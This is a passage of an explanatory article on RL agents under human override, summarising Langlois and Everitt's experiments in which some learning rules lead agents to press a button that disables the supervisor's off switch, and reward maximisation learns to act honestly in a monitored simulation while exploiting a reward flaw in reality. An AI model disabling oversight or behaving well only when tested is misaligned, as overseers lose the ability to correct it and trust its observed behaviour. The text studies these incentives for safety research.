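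She would learn most by running the same plan in a simulator she trusts and comparing its prediction with the extracted model's. Suppose the simulator predicts that a delivery robot's route will break a window. If the extracted model predicts this too, the robot's choices already take the damage into account, so the problem is probably in its goals, and more data about windows won't help. If the extracted model predicts an intact window, the robot's prediction is wrong, and better training data might fix it. She can't distinguish the two cases by watching the robot, because it takes the same route in both.

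This would be hard with a current language agent. The published test of the extraction procedure used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, while an agent working on a computer faces far too many states to list. The supervisor would also have to assume that the agent chooses the same way when she questions it as when it acts, but some training methods discourage agents from doing so.

### When a human overrides the action

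Sometimes a supervisor overrides the action an agent selects. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that an agent's learning rule determines whether it treats the override as part of the result of its action.

Suppose a robot earns 10 for getting through a corridor to its dock. In the corridor, a supervisor replaces "forward" with "stop" half the time, which ends the trip with nothing. The robot could first press a button that disables the supervisor's switch, at a cost of 1. Going straight through the corridor really earns 5 on average, and pressing the button first earns 9. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

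Many learning rules value a move by adding its reward to the value of an action in the next state, but they differ in which action they use:

- *Q-learning* uses the action with the highest value.
- *Virtual Sarsa* uses the action that the policy selected.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that was really carried out.

*Reward maximisation* doesn't value separate actions. It tries out whole policies and keeps the ones that earn the most.

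When the supervisor steps in, the log records "stop", so the lost reward counts against "stop" and not "forward". The value of "forward" stays at 10. The rules therefore give different values to the two routes:

| Learning rule | Straight to the corridor | Button first | Disables the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 9 | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | 9 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | 5 | 9 | Yes |
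| Reward maximisation | 5 | 9 | Yes |

Langlois and Everitt found this pattern in a small grid world with an off switch. They proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, as long as the agent keeps carrying out every action in every state. An agent that never got to carry out "forward" couldn't learn that it gives a reward of 10.

The same blindness can do harm. In another grid world, drinking whisky gave the agent a small reward but made its later actions partly random. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa learned to drink it, while agents trained with the two rules that had led to disabling the off switch avoided it.

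A developer can change this by changing which action the log records. If it recorded the action the robot selected, the value of "forward" under Q-learning would fall to 5, and the robot would press the button. She could therefore record selected actions for accidents such as whisky and executed actions for human overrides. This works only if the override depends on what the agent selects in that state, and not on its behaviour elsewhere.

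### Behaving well only in the simulation

In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the override did depend on behaviour elsewhere. The agent chose whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and then completed it honestly or exploited a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, the reward was 0 for honest work and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, the rewards were 2 and 3. But whenever the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, she aborted the real task and the agent received −3.

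| Learning rule | Where it works | In the simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 1 |
| Reward maximisation | Reality | Honest | Exploits | 3 |

(The rewards leave out a 10% chance that the agent ended up in the setting it hadn't chosen.)

Q-learning compares the reward of 3 available in reality with the reward of 1 available in the simulation, chooses reality, and gets stopped every time. Empirical Sarsa learns that choosing reality ends in −3, so it stays in the simulation. It doesn't learn to hide the exploit, because it accounts for overrides of its later actions but not of the action it is choosing now. Reward maximisation, which the researchers implemented with an evolutionary algorithm, finds the policy that earns the most reward, which is to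 pass the test honestly and then exploit the flaw in reality. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs.

Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best of these because both algorithms make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor, although they earn the least.

Q-learning estimates what follows if an action is carried out, whereas reward maximisation responds to what follows if the agent adopts a policy, including how the supervisor reacts. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes this distinction explicit by representing the agent's decision and the action that takes effect as separate variables. To predict its own results accurately, an agent needs to account for the override, but doing so also gives it a reason to avoid being overridden, which makes it less safe.

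These experiments used tiny environments and didn't include PPO. PPO's critic learns from the rewards agents actually receive, so its estimates should include the effects of later overrides. PPO would therefore probably give agents some incentive to avoid overrides.

An agent that searches a world model raises the same issue. If the model learned from executed actions, "forward" would always work in its rollouts, and the robot would leave the switch alone. If it learned from selected actions, the rollouts would include the supervisor, and a good enough search would find the button.
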